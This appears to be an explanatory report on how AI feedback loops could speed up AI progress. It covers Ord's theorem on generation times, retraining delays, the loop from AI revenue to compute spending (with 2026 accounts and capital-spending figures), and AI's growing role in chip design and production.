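Surprisingly, the theorem implies that the size of each improvement hardly matters to whether a loop has an asymptote. However large the improvements are, the passes must shorten fast enough, and if they do, adding 1 to capability on each pass is enough. Ord compares two extreme loops. In the first, the passes take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. Capability goes from 1 to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years, but there is no asymptote. In the second, the passes shorten very slightly faster and each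 adds less to capability than the last. This loop has an asymptote, but with a first pass of one year it takes about a century to reach it, and its capability is far behind the first loop's for nearly all that time. Whether a loop has an asymptote is therefore a poor guide to how worried anyone should be about the next few years.

### Why doubling time is the wrong quantity

People who track AI progress usually report how long some measure takes to double. Doubling time combines how long each pass through the loop takes with how much it improves capability. A loop that doubles capability in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two seconds. Ord argues that this makes doubling time useful for recognising growth that is faster than exponential, but not for recognising an asymptote.

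The loop that adds A squared once a year shows the problem:

| Pass | Generation time | Capability afterwards | Average doubling time during the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 2 | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 42 | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 1,806 | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 3,263,442 | 1.1 months |

The doubling time falls by nearly half with each pass, much as in Solomonoff's example. But the generation time never changes, so capability never becomes infinite. Someone who extrapolated from the last column alone might wrongly predict a date when it would.

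A different kind of model gives the same result. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, start with the research equation from the previous section and the same averages for λ and β. Without a delay, their version becomes infinite after about 17 months. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents this. Growth is still faster than exponential, because in the long run the total number of doublings is multiplied by r, about 1.39 here, over each delay period. With a six-month delay, that total would itself double roughly every 13 months. Li and colleagues offer their numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

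### The time needed to retrain models

Training is the most obvious delay in the research loop. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

Without retraining, the argument assumes that once AI does all the research, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. This estimate is very uncertain, and Forethought thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. With retraining, a company that wants to double its overall pace also has to halve its training time. It can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software instead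 of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining has a much bigger effect if the pace would otherwise have doubled after one doubling of software, because the company then needs two.

The calculation assumes that a company can spread the training computation over enough chips at once. If it can't, Forethought says, retraining could slow progress much more. On the other hand, the calculation also assumes that research and training happen one after the other, while companies actually keep doing research during a training run.

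Forethought also ran simple simulations in which AI takes over all the research while software is already improving about ten times faster than it did in 2025. Half of the compute goes to finding better algorithms and the other half to continually retraining the model. The table shows how many months pass before the modelled software becomes infinitely good:

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
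|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The bottom row also assumes a faster start. Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long, far more than the 20% figure, because the simulations assume that automation arrives suddenly, when training runs are still long. The 20% figure assumes that companies have gradually shortened their runs as progress sped up. Forethought concludes that such an explosion probably couldn't finish within ten months unless training runs had already become shorter or companies made large gains without retraining, for example through better tools around a model or more efficient ways to run it.

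All these dates depend on training time shrinking towards zero. Eth and Davidson defend that possibility in their longer paper for Forethought. If training efficiency rises 30-fold, a company could cut its training runs to a third of their length and use the remaining tenfold gain for a better model. If it did this repeatedly, they argue, training runs "could eventually approach zero duration".

Ord thinks it much more likely that generation times have a minimum. He doesn't prove this, but he points out how much the delays vary: developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades, designing better pretraining takes months, and rewriting the software around a model takes seconds. The loops that take seconds improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. That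 limit is also the best reply to the idea that gains without retraining could sustain an explosion by themselves.

Ord is surely right that the floor on training time is above zero, since every computation takes some time. How much this matters depends on where the floor is. In Forethought's central case, five software doublings go towards better models for each one that halves training time. If runs start at 100 days and can't get shorter than 30, they reach the floor after models have improved about 400-fold. If the floor is one day, they reach it after models have improved about ten billion-fold, and software might well hit some other limit first. Nobody knows which floor is closer to the truth.

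Ord finds it plausible that once generation times reach the floor, each pass would improve capability by a constant factor. Overall, growth would start out exponential at human speed, accelerate while generation times fall, become exponential again at machine speed, and finally level off. But if the returns to research stayed above 1, each pass could still improve capability by a larger factor than the last, as in Li and colleagues' model, and growth would remain faster than exponential until something else stopped it.

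### Very fast growth without an asymptote

The theorem rules out an intelligence explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' strict sense, where capabilities become infinite, unless generation times fall towards zero fast enough. It still allows an explosion in the looser sense of years of progress within months.

Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than three months. The doublings take two years, one year, six months, and then three months each. Computer speed doesn't become infinite after four years, but after six years computers are about 8,000 times faster than at the start. If every doubling had taken two years, they would be only eight times faster.

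In Ord's example, some measure of AI grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. That pattern has no asymptote either, but if it continued for a year, the measure would rise about 310-fold, compared with threefold at a constant 10% a month.

Progress can be dangerously fast even if it isn't accelerating. Ord stresses that his result doesn't mean that automated AI research is safe or its pace manageable. If AI made research ten times faster and the curve otherwise kept its shape, each year would bring as much progress as a decade of human research. Safety research and society's ability to respond might not speed up nearly as much.

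Ord also warns that nobody can tell from the returns over a limited period whether growth is heading for an asymptote, because weak returns now could be followed by much stronger ones later, or the reverse. An elasticity above 1 is therefore only limited evidence for an explosion. Another kind of evidence is how quickly generation times are falling and how far they could still fall, but outsiders mostly can't see it. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

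## Does AI that pays for its own compute speed progress up or keep the trend going?

Using a model's earnings to build a better model is slow because the money first has to pay for construction and chip manufacturing. 80,000 Hours expects feedback loops outside algorithmic research to take perhaps five to 20 years to change the world dramatically, compared with a few months for the research loop.

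The money loop has six stages. A model becomes able to do useful work. Customers pay for that work. The revenue, or an investor's expectation of revenue, gives the developer a budget. The developer orders chips and power, a data centre opens, and the developer trains a better model there.

### From a paying customer to a better model

Customers can start paying quickly. The number of organisations paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year rose from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 in twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Much of that growth comes from software and office work. But in a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. So this stage seems to take months in programming and probably years in much of the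 economy.

Developers are paid soon after their AI does the work, since many customers pay for each token they use. They then commit the money to compute years in advance. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years and SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029.

The wait between an order and a working data centre is usually the longest, and it depends on the size of the order. Epoch AI estimated these lead times in 2025:

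| What the investment requires | Approximate size | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

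Data centre construction times vary a lot. Elon Musk's xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, while Meta's much larger Hyperion looked likely to take four to five years. Once the data centre opens, the developer still has to run experiments and then a training run of three months or more. With all the stages included, a pass might take about a year for a company that can rent spare chips, and roughly three to five years for one that needs a very large new data centre.

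Epoch AI's best guess is that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. Each pass through the loop would then take longer as the loop adds compute, whereas Ord's theorem requires the passes to get shorter for an asymptote.

Epoch AI applied the estimate to OpenAI, which then had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the company would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times push the date to around 2035. The delay is this long because investors want to see returns on one expansion before paying for the next, so the delays accumulate. If the first 2.2-fold expansion takes a year and each later one takes four months longer than the one before, going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little over nine years instead of a little over five. Epoch AI acknowledges that lead times might grow by only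 four months per tenfold increase, in which case it would take less than seven years.

Epoch AI points out that developers could also keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by taking chips away from other uses. During that time, a chart of training runs would not show that growth in the total stock of compute had already slowed.

### Adding the money to the research loop

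Cunningham and colleagues extend their rule about multiplying elasticities to cover money. They use a method from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which models several fields of research at once. Under the extended rule, progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if three contributions add up to more than 1.

One contribution comes from the research loop. A second comes from training compute and data. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data, and these make AI more capable again. The third comes from experimental and inference compute, which output also pays for and which speed up the search for better algorithms.

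In symbols, each letter stands for an elasticity:

| Symbol | What rises by 1% | What changes as a result |
|---|---|---|
| s | Algorithmic efficiency | AI capability |
| p | AI capability | Pace of algorithmic improvement |
| y | AI capability | Economic output |
| t, d | Training compute, data | AI capability |
| x, i | Experimental compute, inference compute | Pace of algorithmic improvement |

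With β for how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the Jones equation, the condition is

(p × s) / β + y × (t + d) + s × y × (x + i) / β > 1

In an invented example, β is 1, s is 0.5, p is 1.2, y is 0.5, t is 0.5, d is 0.1, x is 0.5 and i is 0.3. The research loop contributes 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.6. Training compute and data contribute 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Experimental and inference compute contribute 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates, but removing any one of these contributions would bring the total below 1. With a fixed stock of chips, the laboratory's progress would fade.

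The result is sensitive to y, the effect of better AI on output. At 0.4 instead of 0.5, the total would be exactly 1.

The condition also assumes that 1% more output increases each year's additions of compute and data by 1%. The loop would be stronger if investment grew faster than output, and weaker if chip makers couldn't keep up with demand. If 1% more output increased the additions by only 0.5%, the contributions that depend on money would halve and the example's total would drop to 0.85.

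"Output" can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue. A single company can usually buy more chips without raising their price much, but prices rise when every AI company tries to buy more at once. Estimates for one company therefore probably overstate how strong the loop is for the industry.

Cunningham and colleagues' three-part version includes no dates, and it applies only if neither the direct effect of past algorithms on new ones nor the loop through training compute and data is self-sustaining on its own. In the example, the research loop fades unless new compute keeps arriving, so any lasting acceleration could happen only as fast as data centres open. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calibration partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

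Nobody has measured the five additional elasticities properly, but a very rough guess is possible for the loop through training compute. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, ten times the training compute raises a model's ECI score by about 15 points, or about a year of progress at the current pace. They also cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If better capabilities caused all of that growth, ten times the compute would bring a little over three times the revenue, and the loop would contribute about 0.5. The same calculation for Anthropic, whose revenue grew about 14-fold in a year, gives about 1.2, which would be enough for acceleration even without the research loop.

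Neither number is reliable, because both include growth that better models didn't cause. Customers were still learning to use models they already had, and Anthropic may have taken some of its sales from competitors. The industry-wide figure is the better estimate, but even that is probably too high.

### What the accounts for 2026 contain

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence on revenue, because a company that sells shares to the public faces legal penalties for misstating its accounts. Anthropic's revenue for the nine months to the end of September 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). OpenAI has postponed its listing to next year, so no equally detailed accounts exist for it.

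The prospectus also gives the cost of compute and infrastructure, which Hindustan Times puts at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. As a share of Anthropic's revenue, that cost fell from 200% to 55%. Customers therefore now pay much of the cost that investors used to cover.

Growth has slowed since. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. At that rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports an annualised run rate of $81 billion at the end of October. A run rate is weaker evidence than actual revenue because it extrapolates a short recent period to a full year. Profit is even less clear, since Mint reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, while thezvi cites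 an adjusted operating margin of 11%.

AI developers rent much of their compute, so much of the construction appears in cloud companies' accounts as capital spending, which covers buildings, chips and other lasting assets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives similar quarterly figures of $207 billion, up from $113 billion. These figures measure AI investment only roughly, because some of the money goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud services.

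Forecasts for 2027 are much less reliable. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects a significant increase, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Bank of America estimates as much as $1,163 billion for the large cloud companies, but that figure comes second-hand from LaC News24, a regional Italian outlet, in *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). It would be about 1.6 times this year's total, though the bank may be counting more companies.

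Most of the money for compute doesn't come from AI. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that advertising and retail support the spending, and that both are slowing. In some cases AI products are taking business from the older ones. According to Finance.ua, Google's managers admit that AI answers don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. AI can therefore reduce the budget for compute as well as increase it, so y should measure the net effect.

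The strain shows in free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. Together with Microsoft and Oracle, the three companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, LaC News24 reports.

### Investors who pay before the revenue exists

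A delayed feedback loop adds little to fast growth, so the loop from AI revenue to more compute would be very weak if developers could spend only what they had already earned. If revenue tripled every year and compute took three years to arrive, developers would have paid for the chips arriving today out of revenue one twenty-seventh the size of today's.

Investors remove most of that handicap by paying early. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund their spending largely with outside investment, and that investors' expectations affect their budgets more than current revenue does. According to thezvi, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its prospectus and still held $131 billion of it. It raised another $107.3 billion in November. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts its commitments to buy compute at nearly $900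 billion, while thezvi puts them at roughly $800 billion. Both figures are about ten times Anthropic's annual run rate, so it can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep paying.

This makes a lagged unlock hard to find in a chart. Suppose that in 2026 investors expect AI to automate a great deal of office work in 2028, and pay for data centres in advance. Compute keeps growing at its usual rate through 2027. When the automation arrives on time, its revenue repays the investors and pays for the next round of data centres, so compute keeps growing at the same rate. Part of the automation's effect was already in the trend before 2028, because investors had paid for data centres in expectation of it. Someone who compared the years before and after 2028 would therefore find no acceleration, and might wrongly conclude that automating office work did nothing.

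The right baseline is a world where nobody expected AI to pay for more compute by automating work. Compute would have grown more slowly in that world from 2026 onwards. If investors expected the automation and it never came, they would presumably stop paying for compute, and its growth would fall below the old trend.

Some of the early money also comes from Anthropic's suppliers and goes back to them as payment for chips or computing. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC all bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one, and several of them are suppliers. A supplier's investment can start the loop early, but eventually customers have to cover the cost. According to Mint, Goldman Sachs doesn't expect Anthropic to have a full year of positive free cash flow until 2030. Investors may not wait that long. The large technology companies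 lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results.

### Faster than the baseline, slower than the past

Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, spending has to grow about 3.2-fold a year to keep that trend going, because 1.4 × 3.2 is about 4.5. The 1.4 figure is a round assumption, not a current measurement.

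Now suppose that spending would grow only 1.5-fold a year without the unlock, and that AI's earnings lift this to 2.5-fold:

| Case | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Time to get 100 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 3.2-fold | 4.5-fold | 3.1 years |
| Without the unlock | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years |
| With the unlock | 2.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 3.7 years |

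The unlock brings the hundredfold increase forward by two and a half years, but compute still grows more slowly than it used to. Someone looking only at the chart would see a slowdown and might call the unlock a disappointment.

If the extra spending takes three years to become working compute, growth is 2.1-fold a year until then and 3.5-fold a year afterwards. The hundredfold increase then takes 4.9 years, so the unlock saves about half as much time as it would without the delay.

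Actual spending lies between the two cases. The cloud companies' 84% increase would buy about 2.6 times as much compute a year under the same assumption, and the Bank of America figure for 2027 would buy about 2.2 times as much. SpaceX, which now owns Colossus, is an exception. Finance.ua reports that the company plans to raise spending from $88.1 billion this year to $278 billion in 2027, close to the old 3.2-fold pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so the assumption of 1.4 may be too low, or AI may be taking a growing share of capital spending.

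### What a compute slowdown would cost

How much AI speeds up progress by paying for its own compute depends on how much slower progress would be with less compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate this for METR's time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves only through experiments, which need compute. Because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so if compute doubled half as often, the time horizon would too.

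In the example above, a time horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would double every 14 months without the unlock and every 8.5 months with it.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown would delay from 2029 to 2033 the point at which AI can complete tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins, and for the same reason a capability that keeps compute growing helps them most.

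The evidence for the model is decent but limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the training methods stay the same. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off at the top. If that levelling off is real, slowdowns cause longer delays, and the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

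The forecast dates are probably too late. OpenAI's projection is more than a year old, and at the ECI's recent pace the time horizon would double in a little over four months if the old relationship between the two measures still held. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that extra research labour, human or AI, can't replace compute, which rules out an explosion from software alone. For anyone who expects such an explosion, the forecast covers only the period before it starts.

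### Where more money stops buying more compute

Some shortages already prevent extra money from buying a proportional amount of compute. The Business Times reports that advanced chips and power for data centres remain scarce. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. Until they expand their factories, a developer with more revenue can outbid its competitors for memory, but more spending across the industry mostly raises prices.

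Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count in which developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects after local resistance in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. That is small beside more than $700 billion of capital spending in a single year, but it could grow. The Korea Times suggests that anger about AI arguably helped Democrats sceptical of data centres win the midterm elections in November, and new laws could affect every project in a state instead of one site at a time.

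Factories and power stations can catch up within a few years, but the size of the economy sets a more lasting limit. The world produces roughly $120 trillion a year, and the four cloud companies' planned spending is about 0.6% of that. If that spending grew 3.2-fold a year, it would exceed world output in less than five years. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass a tenth of world output in about three years. Cunningham and colleagues call this running "out of GDP" and attribute the argument to forthcoming work by Basil Halperin, one of the paper's contributors.

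AI could push the limit back by making the economy grow faster, which would be the money loop on a national scale. There is little sign of this so far. In the survey of executives, firms expected AI to raise their output by an average of 0.8% over the next three years. Today's loop mainly moves money to AI from other uses, which can continue only until AI's share of the economy stops rising. Even if AI then made the world economy grow by 10% a year, several times faster than now, a constant share of it would buy only about 1.5 times as much compute each year, unless chips improved faster than the assumed 1.4-fold a year.

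## What changes when AI designs and makes chips?

Besides earning money to buy chips, AI could help design better ones or build the factories that make them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats chip design and chip production as two separate feedback loops. A third is the software loop, in which AI improves algorithms, training data and the tools around a model.

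In the chip technology loop, AI makes chips better. It takes over research and design at companies like Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by mining the materials and building and running the factories.

### Three loops and their limits

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can observe their own staff doing it and generate the data needed to automate it. They expect chip research to come next. It is also mostly thinking, but its tasks are more varied, and much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies that don't develop AI. Testing a new manufacturing process also takes physical experiments. They expect chip production to come last because it needs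 advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

| Loop | Whose work AI takes over | Main delay | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI researchers | About 3 months to train a new model | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Hardware researchers | Months to adapt factories, then many months to print chips | About a million-fold |
| Chip production | Everyone who builds and runs chip factories | Years to build factories | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

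The last column gives estimates of how far each loop could go before approaching physical limits. For the software loop alone, Davidson and colleagues estimate a 100,000-fold gain from catching up with the efficiency of human learning. They guess that another ten-million-fold gain might be possible beyond that, with very wide uncertainty. Together, these gains would equal around 12 years of growth in effective compute at the recent pace of about tenfold a year.

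They expect chips to improve about 100-fold within today's technology. The rest of the million-fold improvement would require new kinds of chips that approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computation can use. The figure for production depends on how much energy people could capture on Earth. Capturing all the sun's output from space would increase it another billion-fold, but that has little bearing on the next few decades.

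If software improvements alone are enough to make AI progress extremely fast, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and colleagues call an explosion that also needs better chips an AI-technology explosion, and one that needs new factories as well a full-stack explosion. Adding a feedback loop, such as AI designing better chips, can only speed progress up. But an explosion that has to wait for chips or factories would start more gradually than one driven by software alone.

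### Why the slowest loop gets the highest probability

In a companion note, Forethought estimates the probability that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI does all the work: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Forethought calls these estimates very rough. They leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so the true probabilities are lower.

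The returns to software research, r, seem to be around the threshold of 1 or slightly above it, which is why the first figure is close to 50%.

For chips, Forethought starts from historical data in which each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, an r of 5. AI would supply only the thinking. If that makes up 60% of the inputs, r falls to 3. Better chips let a company train more capable models as well as run more of them, which might double r to 6. Forethought then lowers it to about 4 because researchers have already made the easiest improvements, and further because experts believe that today's chip technology is approaching its limits. Most of these steps are judgement calls. Even so, the loop would still pass the threshold if an r of 4 were three times too high.

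The case for chip production depends much less on how hard ideas are to find. If robots can do every job in the supply chain, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories in the same time. That makes r equal to 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r, but in the past, innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

Forethought compares this kind of growth with that of the human population, which took 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people could farm more land, and they thought of better ways to farm it.

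The slowest loop gets the highest figure because it relies mainly on copying, which is more dependable than discovery. The 80% doesn't measure how soon the acceleration arrives. A robot population that doubled in ten years, then in nine, then in eight would meet the condition. The figure also rests on the assumption that robots can do all the work, and nobody has built such robots yet.

Forethought puts the probability of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops, because the values of r add up. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its software efficiency multiplied by its computing power. Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips. Doubling the total research effort then produces 0.7 doublings in software and 0.5 in chips, or 1.2 in total. The company can now run about 2.3 times as many AI researchers, so progress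 accelerates, although neither loop would accelerate alone.

The three loops could also all be weak for the same reason, if extra intelligence helped little with research, perhaps because experiments were the main obstacle. Forethought therefore considers both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more plausible than it would if the loops were independent.

### A model in which research fields help each other

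Tom Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek extend this reasoning to the whole economy in a 2026 working paper published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The previous section's three-part condition comes from their model. In it, progress or automation in one field makes research in other fields more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI software researchers. Growth becomes explosive if these effects, together with the money loop, are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

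Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other fields, and growth still becomes infinite within six years.

A simplified calculation, which doesn't use the simulation's own numbers, shows how automating just 5% of chip research could matter. Suppose r is 0.83 for software, as in the chess data, so the software loop fades on its own. Suppose also that r is 4 for chips and that AI does 5% of chip research. If the contributions of different tasks multiply together, 1% more AI labour raises the total effort in chip research by only 0.05%. The chip loop therefore adds 0.05 × 4, or 0.2, which brings the total to 1.03, and progress accelerates very gradually. If r for chips were 3, the total would be 0.98 and progress would fade. A little automation in a field with high returns can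 therefore decide the outcome when software is close to the threshold.

The multiplication is a generous assumption, because the 95% of the work that people still do could hold research back unless automation kept spreading quickly.

The simulation's six years are also not a forecast. Ord's theorem requires generation times to approach zero for infinite growth, and a pass through a chip factory takes far too long to meet that condition. The simulation is stronger evidence that modest automation outside software could matter than it is for any particular date.

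### What AI has done in chip design so far

To make a chip, architects decide what it should do and engineers write code that describes its logic. They check the code, lay out the circuits and send the finished design to a factory, a step called tape-out. AI now helps with almost all of these steps, but much more with some than with others.

Google was among the first large companies to use AI to help design its own AI chips. Its AlphaChip system arranges blocks of circuitry. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that over three generations of chips, AlphaChip laid out a growing share of the design and used less wiring than Google's engineers did. According to Google DeepMind (2026), a newer system called AlphaEvolve, which writes and tests programs, is now a regular tool in chip design, and one circuit it proposed went into the company's next generation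 of chips. Google has an interest in reporting good results, but it also relies on these chips itself.

Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that Nvidia trains specialised models on its own design files and documents. This partly answers the worry that AI can't learn chip design because the knowledge is inside chip companies, since those companies can train the models themselves.

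The best-documented case is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom to run trained models. OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly because OpenAI's models sped up the work. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*, a chip like this usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, so the work seems to have gone about three to four times as fast as usual.

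But the two figures start at different points. ServeTheHome (2026) counts the nine months from the first code describing the chip's logic. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counts about 16 months from hiring the first team to tape-out in November 2025. That is roughly 1.5 to 2.3 times faster than two to three years.

AI doesn't explain all of that either. Shan and colleagues also credit a large budget, pragmatic design choices and an exceptional team. According to OpenAI figures reported by Tom's Hardware, AI improved one type of multiplier in the chip by 56% over the human design and reduced the area of two larger components by 10% and 8%. These gains are useful but small compared with the difference between generations of chips. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system does 5.4 times as much work per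 megawatt as its earlier GB200.

Two more ambitious claims come from startups. Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that AI had designed almost all of its Redwood chip in under two weeks, after two human architects wrote the specification. No factory has made the chip, so Redwood runs on reprogrammable hardware, and its claimed 3.4-fold advantage in performance per watt over a small Nvidia computer is a projection. In November, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) described Frostbite, a processor that AI agents designed, including its architecture. In tests before manufacturing, Frostbite achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple processor that executes instructions in order. On the 15 test programs that AI hadn't tuned, the ratio was 3.83.

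Designers elsewhere will soon have similar tools. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys, one of the three companies that dominate chip design software, plans to release a platform with seven specialised agents by the end of 2026. Empyrean, a smaller competitor, claims that its agent cut a layout task from four weeks to one. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) warns that all such figures come from the vendors or their customers and often use different baselines. Synopsys says that human engineers must always stay involved.

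This progress is partly because much of chip design resembles programming. An agent proposes a change, and older, reliable software checks whether the circuit still works. This work suits AI much better than the chip research Davidson and colleagues describe, which involves physical experiments. They acknowledge that delays differ greatly between parts of the loop. A factory can often print a new chip design straight away, whereas a better ASML machine has to be built and installed first. AI is moving quickly into chip design, but there is much less evidence that it has sped up improvements to chipmaking machines.

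### From a finished design to more compute

A faster design helps only as much as the rest of the process allows. The stages take very different amounts of time:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Concept to tape-out, usual for an advanced chip | 2 to 3 years |
| Hiring to tape-out, Jalapeño | About 16 months |
| Tape-out to first customer shipments, Nvidia's Rubin | About 10 months |
| Tape-out to most of the planned output, Jalapeño | About 2 years |
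| Printing as many AI chips as already exist | About 1 year |
| Building a new leading-edge factory | 4 to 5 years |

OpenAI originally aimed for a first deployment by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year.

Suppose a new chip normally takes 30 months to design and another 24 months to reach large volumes, or 54 months in total. Jalapeño's 16 months of design would shorten this to 40 months, about a quarter less. If AI designed the chip instantly, the whole process would still take 24 months, so faster design alone could make it at most 2.25 times as fast. The limit would be higher for an experienced company like Nvidia, which gets its first systems to customers much sooner.

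AI could still make each new chip much better. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) cites estimates from interviews with chip experts. An AI that designed chips 100 times faster than people might raise computing power per dollar 1.5- to 4-fold in a year, which Forethought translates into hardware progress two to four times faster. A perfect design for a graphics chip, the usual type of AI chip, might bring a 10- to 100-fold gain or more. Spread over two years, that would make hardware progress 4 to 14 times faster. These estimates are informed guesses about technology that doesn't exist, but they suggest that better design could matter a great deal even without new factories.

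How better chips affect AI progress also depends on what they do. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip isn't designed for training new models, so the company still depends on Nvidia and others for that, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Jalapeño can still help indirectly, because it provides the kind of compute needed to run AI researchers, and serving customers on it could free other chips for training.

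### Does a slow loop matter less?

Having AI design and make chips clearly matters less at first. How much it matters later depends on whether the faster loop, in which AI improves software, runs out of improvements. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves about 1,000-fold very quickly and then slows down, so further progress has to wait for better chips and more factories.

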